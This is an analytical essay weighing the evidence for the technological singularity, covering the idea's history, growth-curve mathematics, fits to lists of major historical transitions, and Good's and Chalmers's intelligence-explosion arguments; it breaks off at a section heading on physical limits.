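# Is the technological singularity a well-supported hypothesis or a hunch? The historical evidence, and the argument that machines have no beliefs or desires

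## What the singularity hypothesis claims

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence drives change faster than people can follow or predict. Mathematicians use the word "singularity" for a place where a quantity grows past every finite limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero, and physicists use it for the centre of a black hole. Writers on the future borrowed the word to describe a break in history. Shanahan (2012), in *Satori Before Singularity*, gives the usual version of the hypothesis, in which technical progress will lead to an artificial intelligence (AI) about as capable as a person, that AI will design a markedly more capable successor, and a series of ever more capable machines will follow. Such a series would lead to superintelligence, a system that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task.

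Some people instead use the name to mean only that technology is speeding up, and others to mean that the future has become impossible to foresee. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another, so they need separating before anyone can judge how well supported the hypothesis is.

### Where the idea came from

The word "singularity" first appeared in this sense in the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase. It follows a remark about whether people would go on valuing abstract science and does not mention intelligent machines.

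The statistician I. J. Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by declaring that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. He defined it as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

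Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its present name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that the creation of greater-than-human intelligence was essential; without it, he thought, faster technology would bring only a glut of riches that people never properly absorbed. This intelligence might come from AI, but he also thought that large computer networks might "wake up", people might become superhuman through close links with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. Relying mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, he wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave calendar years because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

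The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a wide public. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) describes a future period in which technological change is so fast, and its effects so deep, that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines rather than lose to them. In a question-and-answer piece about the book, he predicted that the hardware and software for human-level intelligence would exist by the end of the 2020s, and he set the singularity at 2045. The date usually given for human-level intelligence is 2029, the year by which he bet that a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to converse well enough to be taken for a person.

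Good's deadline passed without an ultraintelligent machine. Vinge's range still has about four years to run, and both of Kurzweil's dates lie ahead.

### Three claims under one name

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings of the term in the literature and sorted the main ones into three groups: accelerating change, a limit to prediction, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had made the same division in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He gave each claim a modest core and a strong form. He thought the cores support each other but the strong forms tend to contradict each other.

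The first claim is that technological change accelerates. Technology helps people make more technology, so change is faster today than it was 500 years ago, and anyone who judges the coming decades by the past few will expect too little change. In its strong form, the claim is that change follows a curve smooth enough to predict when particular inventions, including AI, will arrive. Historical records of population, economic output, the price of computation, or the dates of major transitions are direct evidence for or against acceleration. Major transitions are events, such as the start of farming or writing, that people take to open a new stage of life or history. Kurzweil's best-known chart plots the gaps between them. Technological change could accelerate even if people did all the research and no machine ever thought.

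Vinge put more weight on the failure of prediction. He reported that science-fiction writers already felt an opaque wall across the future, because their most careful extrapolations ended in something unknowable. Yudkowsky's strong version of this claim uses an analogy with chess, in which you would have to play as well as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue to know where it would move. It concludes that nobody can say anything about a world that smarter minds have made. That conclusion is doubtful, because a spectator who cannot predict the computer's next move can still expect it to win. Kurzweil similarly replies that physicists draw conclusions about black holes without having been inside one.

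It is also hard to say what evidence would support the prediction claim. A record of forecasts that got worse as machines became more capable would be relevant, but forecasts fail for other reasons too. Sandberg describes an economic model in which ordinary adjustments of supply and demand can become chaotic. Small uncertainties about the present then grow exponentially, so nobody can predict prices beyond a certain horizon, even though the model includes no superhuman mind.

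Good's explosion depends on a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system does the research that produces its more capable successor. Yudkowsky compared the strong form to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is below one, the reaction dies away. The explosion claim is in principle the most testable of the three, since researchers could measure how much AI research machines do and how much extra progress results. There may be more than one loop. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes AI that improves software, chip technology and chip production, with delays that range from the time it takes to train a new model to the time it takes to build a factory. Software improvements too weak to cause an explosion alone might still cause one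 in combination with better chips.

Sandberg points out that fitting a curve to historical data presupposes that the singularity is the outcome of some large process already under way. He concludes that such data can probably neither support nor refute claims about an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. Showing that history has or has not accelerated therefore does little to support or undermine Good's argument for explosive self-improvement by machines.

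An example from Yudkowsky shows how the strong forms conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the state of computing in 2099. The forecast contradicts Vinge's claim that we can't foresee what superhuman minds will do. It also contradicts Good's explosion, because research would no longer move at the speed of human brains and computing power should rise faster than the old trend. If computing stayed on that trend for years after machines took over the research, this would support Kurzweil's curves and count against the strong explosion claim.

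Kurzweil uses all three. In his questions and answers, he derives dates from exponential trends, compares the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, and forecasts machines that repeatedly improve their own design, faster each time. The announcements by several technology executives in 2026 that the singularity has begun are ambiguous in the same way.

### Three growth curves

Writers use "accelerating" to describe different growth curves, which have different implications. In the formulas below, x is whatever is growing (population, output, knowledge), dx/dt is the speed at which it grows, and k is a constant.

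A quantity grows exponentially when its speed of growth is proportional to its size (dx/dt = kx), so its percentage growth rate and doubling time stay constant. Money at a fixed rate of compound interest grows this way.

Hyperbolic growth follows dx/dt = kx². The percentage growth rate, kx, rises with x, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Such growth might occur if more people had more ideas and those ideas made it possible to feed more people.

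Logistic growth follows dx/dt = kx(1 − x/K), where K is a ceiling. While x is tiny compared with K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As x nears K, that term approaches zero and growth slows to a stop. Sandberg suggests that science could have such a ceiling because the number of useful facts about nature may be limited, and the remaining ones get harder to find.

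All three curves start at 1. The exponential and hyperbolic curves both double in the first ten years, and the logistic curve has the same k as the exponential one and a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 20 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 4 | infinite | 4.0 |
| 50 | 32 | – | 31 |
| 100 | 1,024 | – | 506 |
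| 150 | 32,768 | – | 970 |

The hyperbolic curve takes 10 years to double, then 5, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on. These intervals add up to 20 years, so the curve doubles infinitely many times before year 20. The exponential curve doubles every 10 years, so it has doubled only a finite number of times by any given date. The logistic curve never reaches 1,000.

The exponential and logistic columns stay within about 3 per cent of each other for the first 50 years, a difference smaller than the error in most long historical series. By year 100 the exponential value is twice the logistic one. An observer at year 50 could not tell from the data whether growth had a ceiling, let alone how high it was.

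Kurzweil argues from exponential growth and from what he calls "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Neither reaches infinity at any date. Kurzweil accepts this, saying that the growth rates will still be finite, though so steep that they look vertical. He explains the word "singularity" with the curve 1/x, which rises without limit at a definite point, but his own curves have no such point. He instead offers the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable. The knee's position depends on how the curve is drawn, and it moves to a later date if the vertical axis covers a larger range.

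If 2045 is special, then, the reason must lie outside the curve. Kurzweil singles out that year because he expects the machine intelligence created in it to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, an assessment of his dates, finds it unclear why this would be profoundly disruptive when the events he predicts for the early 2030s would not be. The objection seems right, since a billion is a round number and he would need a further argument to show that people can no longer follow events at that point and not ten years earlier.

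Small changes in a model's assumptions can change the kind of growth it predicts. If dx/dt is proportional to x raised to a power even slightly above 1, x becomes infinite at a finite date. Sandberg reports an even finer distinction from work by the roboticist Hans Moravec. If the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of x, growth is double exponential and x stays finite, but if it rises with the square of the logarithm, x becomes infinite at a definite time. It is hard to see how anyone could distinguish these two cases using historical data.

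Few if any writers believe in infinite progress, so the hypothesis can't be dismissed, as critics sometimes do, just because nothing real becomes infinite. Sandberg notes that the equations of gravity also contain infinities, which physicists take to mark where the theory stops applying. Similarly, if a hyperbola fitted past growth well, that would be a reason to think that growth must change character before the date at which the formula reaches infinity. The fit would not show whether growth would leap into something new or level off.

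### What separates a supported hypothesis from a hunch

A hunch may turn out to be true, but it gives other people little reason to believe it. Yudkowsky asked that any account of the singularity have "an internal structure of argument, not just a definition". He rejected an older usage, which defined the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, because nothing followed from that definition. His requirement is a good start, and four tests make it more specific.

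A supported hypothesis explains what causes the growth and why it should continue. Equations that predict explosive growth are not enough, because they are easy to write. Almost any self-reinforcing quantity grows at least exponentially, as Sandberg remarks, and models with increasing returns readily produce infinities. The parts of the model need to correspond to things that researchers can examine separately from the forecast.

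It also rests on data gathered for another purpose, which are safer because nobody picked them to produce a singularity. Sandberg mentions Gerald Hawkins's "mindstep equation", which gives dates for fundamental shifts in human thought and converges on 2053, but Hawkins based it on five data points. Larger collections have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Recent events are better documented and look more dramatic to people living near them, and someone who expects a singularity may pick both the events and the type of curve that produce one.

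A hypothesis also needs predictions that could fail, and Vinge made some fairly good ones. Besides giving dates, he said that if he was wrong, hardware performance would begin to level off early in the 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of design, and people would be left with very powerful machines that never woke up. He also expected automation to take over higher and higher level jobs and radical ideas to spread faster as the singularity approached, but these are weaker tests because both could happen without a singularity. Kurzweil's forecast that the twenty-first century will see some 20,000 years of progress, at the rate of the year 2000, is even harder to test because there is no agreed unit for measuring progress.

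Finally, the hypothesis has to fit the data better than its rivals do. An exponential curve's fit to fifty years of data is weak evidence if a logistic curve fits equally well, as it does in the worked example. Choosing between them would require either data from the later part of the curve or independent knowledge of the logistic curve's ceiling, such as how much harder discoveries become once researchers have made the easy ones.

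## The argument from shortening gaps between major transitions

About two billion years passed between the origin of life on Earth and the first complex cells, but only fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. Several writers have listed the major transitions over this history and found that the gaps between them shrink regularly enough to calculate a date when they would reach zero. Most of these dates fall between 2004 and 2029.

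### Kurzweil's chart

Kurzweil's chart, "Countdown to Singularity", plots each event as a point. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago it happened, and the vertical axis shows the number of years until the next event on the list. The origin of life is at the top left and the personal computer at the bottom right. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step divides the number of years by ten. Kurzweil also prints a version with an ordinary time axis, on which nearly everything since the first apes merges into the right-hand edge.

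Kurzweil's points lie along a roughly straight line that slopes down towards the present. If one event is ten times nearer to the present than another, the gap after it is about ten times shorter. If transitions came at a steady pace, say one every hundred million years, the line would be horizontal. Kurzweil reads the slope as "continual acceleration", because the same proportional shortening runs through biological evolution and human technology without a visible break.

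Kurzweil chose the events on this chart. To show that the line does not depend on his choice, he plots fifteen lists together, including Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar" and timelines from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. The compilers disagree about dates and which events to include, so the line widens into a band, but the slope is the same. This is fair evidence that the pattern does not come from Kurzweil's selection alone. It is weaker than fifteen separate confirmations, because the physicist Theodore Modis compiled two of the lists largely from the others.

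### The lists of Modis and Panov

Modis merged similar events from his sources into 28 clusters, which he called canonical milestones, and counted their dates back from 2000. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov presented a similar analysis at a Moscow seminar in November 2003. His list has 20 entries, which he called phase transitions. The entries given here come from Korotayev (2025), *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, which reprints both lists.

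| Modis | Panov |
|---|---|
| Origin of life, 4 billion years ago | Origin of life, 4 billion years ago |
| First complex cells, 2 billion years ago | Oxygen crisis, 1.5 billion years ago |
| Cambrian explosion, plants on land, 430 million years ago | Cambrian explosion, 590–510 million years ago |
| First primates, asteroid collision, 54.6 million years ago | Mammals take over from dinosaurs, 66 million years ago |
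| First stone tools, 2.2 million years ago | First stone tools, 2.0–1.6 million years ago |
| Agriculture, 11,000 years ago | Agriculture, 12,000–9,000 years ago |
| Wheel, writing, early empires, 4,907 years ago | Cities, states and writing, 4000–3000 BC |
| Renaissance, printing press, 539 years ago | Printing, first manufactures, AD 1450–1550 |
| Steam engine, political revolutions, 225 years ago | Steam, electricity, mechanized industry, 1830–1840 |
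| DNA structure, transistor, nuclear energy, 50 years ago | Information revolution, 1950 |
| Internet, human genome, 5 years ago | Collapse of the communist bloc, global information networks, 1991 |

The table makes the lists look more alike than they are, because it pairs entries that roughly match. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them correspond. Only the origin of life has more or less the same name and date in both lists.

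Modis and Panov each told Korotayev that they had not known of the other's work. He compared their references and found no source in common. Modis used Western works in English, and most of Panov's sources were Russian. Korotayev says he had "serious doubts" when he first saw such calculations, and he still has many complaints about the two men's choice and dating of milestones. He began to take the lists seriously only when he found that nearly the same equation described both. Critics of the lists point out that the two men could still have shared an idea of what counts as important, even though they used different sources.

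### From gaps to a date

Gaps that shrink by a constant factor add up to a finite time, however many of them there are. Suppose that one gap lasts 900 years, the next 300, the next 100, and so on, each a third of the one before. Call the total S:

S = 900 + 300 + 100 + …

A third of the total is S/3 = 300 + 100 + …, which is the same series without its first term. Subtracting gives S − S/3 = 900, so S = 1,350. Infinitely many transitions therefore fit into 1,350 years. The first six gaps take up all but about two of those years, and the tenth gap lasts about 17 days.

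The time left before the end is always one and a half times the current gap, so it is 1,350 years when the gap is 900 and 450 years when the gap is 300. Had the gaps halved each time, it would always be twice the current gap. Anyone who knows the current gap and how fast the gaps shrink can therefore work out the end date.

Korotayev does this for a whole list at once, in an analysis that he first published as *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018). He begins, as Panov had done, by turning each gap into a rate. Modis puts the industrial revolution 225 years before 2000 and modern physics 100 years before it, so the gap is 125 years and the rate at the industrial revolution is 1/125, or 0.008 transitions per year. He then looks for a formula of the form

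y = C/(t* − t)^β

where y is the rate, t is the date, and t* is an unknown future date at which the rate becomes infinite. The computer chooses C, β and t* so that the curve passes as close as possible to all the points. Korotayev measures the fit by R², the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, which is 1 for a perfect fit.

| List | Fitted equation | R² | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
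| Modis, as Kurzweil uses it | y = 2.054/(2029 − t)^1.003 | 0.9989 | 2029 |
| Panov | y = 1.886/(2027 − t)^1.01 | 0.9991 | 2027 |

Both exponents are so close to 1 that Korotayev drops them, which leaves the hyperbola y = C/(t* − t). It satisfies dy/dt = y²/C, the equation for hyperbolic growth with k = 1/C. C is the ratio of the time left before t* to the current gap between transitions, and it was 1.5 in the example above. If C is near 2, each gap is about half as long as the one before. Transitions then come about once in a thousand years when t* is two thousand years away, and about once a century when it is two hundred years away.

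Modis's dates show how closely the curve follows individual gaps. The last column of this table comes from the simplified equation y = 2.054/(2029 − t).

| Modis's milestone | Actual gap to the next one | Gap on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 2 billion years | 1.95 billion |
| Cambrian explosion | 220 million | 209 million |
| First primates, asteroid collision | 26.1 million | 26.6 million |
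| First stone tools | 1.6 million | 1.1 million |
| Agriculture | 6,093 | 5,370 |
| Renaissance | 314 | 277 |
| Industrial revolution | 125 | 124 |
| Modern physics | 50 | 63 |
| DNA structure, transistor | 45 | 38 |

One short formula fits four billion years remarkably well, but R² makes the fit look more exact than it is. The gaps on the list range from six billion years to 45 years, a factor of more than 100 million, so an error of 20 or even 50 per cent hardly lowers R².

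The date is less secure than the shape of the curve. Moving t* by a century barely affects the fit to events millions of years ago, so the date depends on a handful of recent entries. If C stays at 2.054, the industrial revolution alone would give 2032, modern physics 2003, and the cluster around DNA and the transistor 2042. The date also varies with the method. Panov got 2004 by applying a somewhat different calculation to his own list. Korotayev also mentions Sergey Grinchenko, who got 1981 from another series in 2001, and the historian Henry Adams, who in 1909 calculated both 1921 and 2025.

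Both lists stop before 2000, so they provide no test of the steepest part of the curve. Extending the formula from the last of Modis's milestones gives further transitions at about 2012, 2020, 2024 and the late summer of 2026, each as important as printing or the steam engine, and then infinitely many more before 2029.

### The shape of the curve

Kurzweil describes the acceleration as exponential, but Korotayev fitted an exponential curve to the same list and got an R² of only 0.2755. On that curve, transitions would now arrive about once every 140,000 years. The fit is poor because a constant doubling time cannot match both the slow change of the first billions of years and the rapid change of the last few centuries.

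On logarithmic axes like Kurzweil's, a hyperbola gives a straight line and an exponential curve does not. Korotayev finds it odd that Kurzweil missed this, since the milestones follow the curve 2/x and Kurzweil uses 1/x to explain the word "singularity". The hyperbola that best fits Kurzweil's evidence therefore reaches infinity, although his own growth curves do not.

In Kurzweil's defence, he also argues for double exponential growth, whereas Korotayev compares the hyperbola only with ordinary exponential growth. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) says that the rate of major technical change currently doubles about every ten years, but he does not claim that it always did. On the fitted hyperbola, the rate doubles each time half the remaining years have passed. That took 100 years from 1829 and would take 14 or 15 years from 2000. Kurzweil's figure was therefore roughly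 right when he wrote.

### The law of accelerating returns

A curve gives no reason to expect the trend to continue. Kurzweil's reason is what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which he applies to both biological evolution and technology. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) says he sees the law as proof that the singularity is inevitable.

Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, bases the law on positive feedback, in which each stage of evolution produces more capable methods that help create the next stage. DNA, for example, gave living things a precise way to record what had worked. The basic animal body plans of the Cambrian explosion let organs such as the brain evolve faster, and engineers now use existing computers to design new ones. In another feedback loop, people spend more on developing a technology as it becomes more cost-effective.

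Kurzweil accepts that progress in any particular method eventually levels off, following a logistic curve, or S-curve. But he argues that when a method nears its limit, inventors turn to a new one, and the series of S-curves adds up to continued exponential growth. His main example is computing. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers, as their makers moved from electromechanical parts to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed for a given price doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time of his essay. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to take over.

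He also gives a small mathematical model. Let W be the knowledge of how to build computers and V the computing power that a fixed sum buys. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that people gain new knowledge at a speed proportional to V. It follows that dW/dt = kW, which is exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, k is no longer constant but rises exponentially, and growth becomes double exponential. (The formula that Kurzweil prints for this case actually simplifies to an exponential of t², which rises more slowly, but his assumptions do lead to the double exponential.)

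The model does not produce the hyperbola in the lists, which would require stronger feedback. If V grew with the square of W, for instance, the equation would become dW/dt = kW², which is hyperbolic growth. Kurzweil calls his assumption conservative because separate innovations multiply each other's effects, so he might accept stronger feedback. But the argument would then depend on how much a given increase in knowledge speeds up the search for more, which the dates of major transitions do not measure. The computing data are better evidence for the feedback because anyone can check prices and speeds, but they cover only one technology over one century.

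Kurzweil's claim that a new method always arrives in time is also an inference from past cases, namely the four such changes that computing had gone through when he wrote. He argues that evolutionary processes, unlike rabbits in a new habitat, have almost unlimited resources, because each stage provides better tools for the next and a changing environment keeps creating new options. He does think that matter and energy ultimately limit computation, but he doesn't expect people to approach that limit this century.

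### What happens at the date

Few of these writers expect infinitely many transitions. The historian Akop Nazaretyan, whom Korotayev quotes, comes closest when he writes that around the middle of the century the hyperbola becomes vertical and the intervals between transitions vanish. Korotayev replies that the calculations do not even give a mid-century date.

Korotayev's conclusion is nearly the opposite of Kurzweil's. He sees no reason to expect technology to speed up by several orders of magnitude around 2027 or 2029. He thinks the date more likely marks an inflection point, where acceleration gives way to a lasting slowdown, and he believes the slowdown began some decades ago. His main reason is that world population followed the same kind of hyperbola, one that would have reached infinity in November 2026, but departed from it in the early 1970s.

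Other researchers share his view. Panov later studied the slowing of scientific and technical growth, and Modis, who later rejected the singularity, interprets the peak he found around 2000 as an inflection point. David LePoire, who also studies these long trends, lists more expensive energy, fewer fundamental discoveries in physics and the cost of protecting the environment as causes of a slowdown.

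The comparison with population shows that a good hyperbolic fit can fail well before the singularity date it predicts. It is weaker evidence that technology will slow, because population growth slowed when people had fewer children, and this need not slow invention. Korotayev answers that the two curves describe two sides of one process. If he is wrong, a forecast that technology will slow needs separate evidence.

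Kurzweil, by contrast, expects "a rupture in the fabric of human history". He means that it would be a rupture for people with unaided brains, who could no longer follow what was happening. To convey the speed, he imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, for whom one year would be like a millennium. With a factor of a million, an hour would bring a century of progress.

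One objection is that the gaps cannot keep shrinking to months and then days if people need years to learn a new technology and build on it. Kurzweil agrees that unaided people could not keep up, but says the trend will continue because machines will take over the thinking. People or slower processes brought about every transition on the lists, so the lists cannot show that machines will be able to do this.

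## The argument from machines that improve machines

If machines took over research, its pace would depend on how much each generation of machines could improve on the last, so the dates of past transitions would be a poor guide to it. Good's 1965 argument starts from the possibility of machines improving machines.

### Good's argument

Good put the argument in three sentences. In separate steps, it runs as follows:

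1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass anyone at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Each of those machines could in turn design a better one.
5. So there would be an intelligence explosion, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 1 is true by definition, and step 3 follows from the first two. Step 4, which Good did not spell out, is the weak one. Each machine might improve on the last by less, and shrinking improvements can go on forever without adding up to much. Step 5 also moves from what machines could do to what would happen, although someone might stop them. Good expected the first machine to contain vast artificial neural circuits, but he did not claim to know how its successors would work, because machines would design them.

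### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing steps. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues:

1. Within centuries, someone will build AI.
2. Within decades of the first AI, AI+ will follow.
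3. Within decades of the first AI+, AI++ will follow.
4. So AI++ will exist within centuries, or a little later.

Each step is conditional on no "defeater" getting in the way. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples include war, a shortage of resources, a ban, or a lack of interest in building a successor. Chalmers keeps the definition narrow because the conclusion would be almost trivial if "defeater" covered anything that might prevent a singularity. He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that people or machines decide not to build a successor.

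He supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine and that engineers will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce it faster. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so the argument does not require a machine to be conscious or to understand anything.

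The second premise depends on whether people first build AI by a method that is easy to extend to greater intelligence. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but as Chalmers remarks, better sex would not produce more intelligent children. A more exact simulation of a brain would not be more intelligent than the brain either. Programs and learning algorithms, however, nearly always leave room for improvement.

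The third premise contains Good's explosion. Suppose people build a machine somewhat more intelligent than themselves. Since it is a better designer than they are, it can design a machine better than any they could have designed, and therefore better than itself. Its successor can do the same, and so on. To ensure the gains don't fade, Chalmers assumes his "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

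This thesis matters because Good's step 4 allows intelligence either to keep growing or to level off. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, no generation is more than about 21 per cent above the start.

Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but his evidence against them is weak. He points out that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) objects that this is a single case from the very start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. Thorstad also objects that the example conflates intelligence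 with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Both objections seem right, and the proportionality thesis needs better support.

Some critics doubt that intelligence is a single quantity. Chalmers replies that the argument works for any capacity if more of it brings a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it. Programming ability might be one such capacity. Chalmers leaves open whether an explosion in programming ability would also increase scientific or political ability.

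Neither Good nor Chalmers uses the dates of past transitions. Their arguments would fail if each machine improved on the last by less and less, even if those dates fit a hyperbola perfectly. In 2010 Chalmers also distrusted forecasts based on trends in computer hardware, because he thought the main thing missing was the right software.

### When growth speeds up

Economists who study research have a formula that makes the proportionality thesis more precise. Let A be the capability of AI and R the amount of research that goes into improving it. Leaving out a constant that sets the unit of time,

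growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research helps. If λ is 1, doubling research doubles the growth rate. If λ is lower, the growth rate less than doubles because some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder progress becomes as A rises. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given amount of research produces.

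When people do the research, R depends on how many of them companies hire. When AI does it, R depends on A, because the same computers supply more research as the AI that runs on them improves. Suppose that R rises in step with A. Replacing R with A in the formula gives

growth rate of A = A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, and if β is larger, growth slows.

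Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of A takes 12 months. If β is 0.5, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.5, or 1.41, so the next doubling takes 0.71 times as long. The doublings take 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 months and so on, for a total of 12/(1 − 0.71), or about 41 months. If β is 1.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before.

| Capability reaches | Months if β = 0.5 | Months if β = 1 | Months if β = 1.5 |
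|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the start | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 times | 20 | 24 | 29 |
| 8 times | 26 | 36 | 53 |
| 32 times | 34 | 60 | 135 |
| 1,024 times | 40 | 120 | 898 |
| Infinity | 41 | never | never |

A thousandfold improvement takes a little over three years in the first case and 75 years in the last, even though the first doubling takes a year in both.

An older argument assumes a more extreme case. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described it in 1985, and Chalmers quotes Yudkowsky's short version from 1996. If computing speed doubles every two years of designers' work, and the designers are AIs whose own speed doubles with it, then each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three, so all the doublings fit into four years. This corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0, which means improvements never get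 harder to find.

The formula also shows that an explosion can still happen when discoveries get harder. If β is 0.5, then by the time A has risen 1,024-fold, a given amount of research produces only one thirty-second of the growth it did at the start. But there is 1,024 times as much research, so A grows 32 times faster. Critics therefore have to show that the difficulty of discoveries rises faster than the supply of research, or that AI cannot supply all the research that progress requires.

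### Are discoveries getting harder too fast?

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that science runs into a "complexity brake". In a passage reprinted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they say that the brain's structure gets harder to understand as scientists learn more, because closer study keeps revealing more variation. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out their reasoning. Human-level AI requires hardware and also software, which engineers could get by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain well enough by 2045 would require science to accelerate massively.

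This argument concerned when the first human-level AI would arrive. AI companies have since made most of their progress by the third route, training large networks without a detailed theory of the brain, so the difficulty of neuroscience has held them back less than Allen expected. The brake could still apply to AI research if each improvement made systems harder to understand. That would be a reason to expect a large β, but Allen and Greaves gave no figure to compare with λ.

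The best-known figures come from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Their main example is Moore's law. Thorstad reports that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so it took eighteen times as much research to keep chips improving at the same rate. Other fields show similar declines. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and his colleagues found that research productivity halves every 13 years.

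Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back. People catch the easiest fish first, which leaves the harder ones even for a better angler. AI systems doing research would therefore meet diminishing returns as people do, and even a small decline in returns would compound over many rounds of self-improvement.

However, the supply of research would compound as well. When growth is steady, the ratio λ/β equals the number of times the result doubles for each doubling of research effort. Economists call this ratio r, the returns to research, and growth speeds up when r is above 1. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort grew eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings. So r was about 5 for semiconductors, the field that people most often cite to show that ideas are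 getting harder to find.

The estimate for the whole economy supports the opposite conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) cites an estimate by Bloom and his co-authors that the return on research there is 0.32. The researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reply that a richer economy can also build more machines and run more AI workers, and that the two effects together could still produce hyperbolic growth. The Foundation expects the return to fall from 0.32 towards zero unless there is a major breakthrough. Diminishing returns evidently differ too much between fields for a general rule to settle the case of AI.

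The chip figure does not show that better chips would have caused an explosion, because a chip with twice the transistors does not do twice the research. Thorstad makes the related objection that transistor counts rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, yet few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study of chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling, in which computing power grew exponentially but performance grew only linearly.

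The scale of measurement affects this result. In chess, a 400-point lead in Elo rating means expected odds of about ten to one, so a straight-line rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers concedes that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithm of the first, on which it fails. The condition requires a measure of how much research a machine can do, and neither ratings nor odds provide one.

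Thorstad's argument is stronger when he says that high growth must last. For a machine to become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person, r must stay above 1 through many doublings. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a model in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. Bostrom supports such scenarios partly with examples of quick gains, such as simplifying the first simulated brain so that it runs faster, or training a system on the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that these gains are plausible but sees no reason to expect them to continue once developers have made the easy improvements.

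### Physical limits

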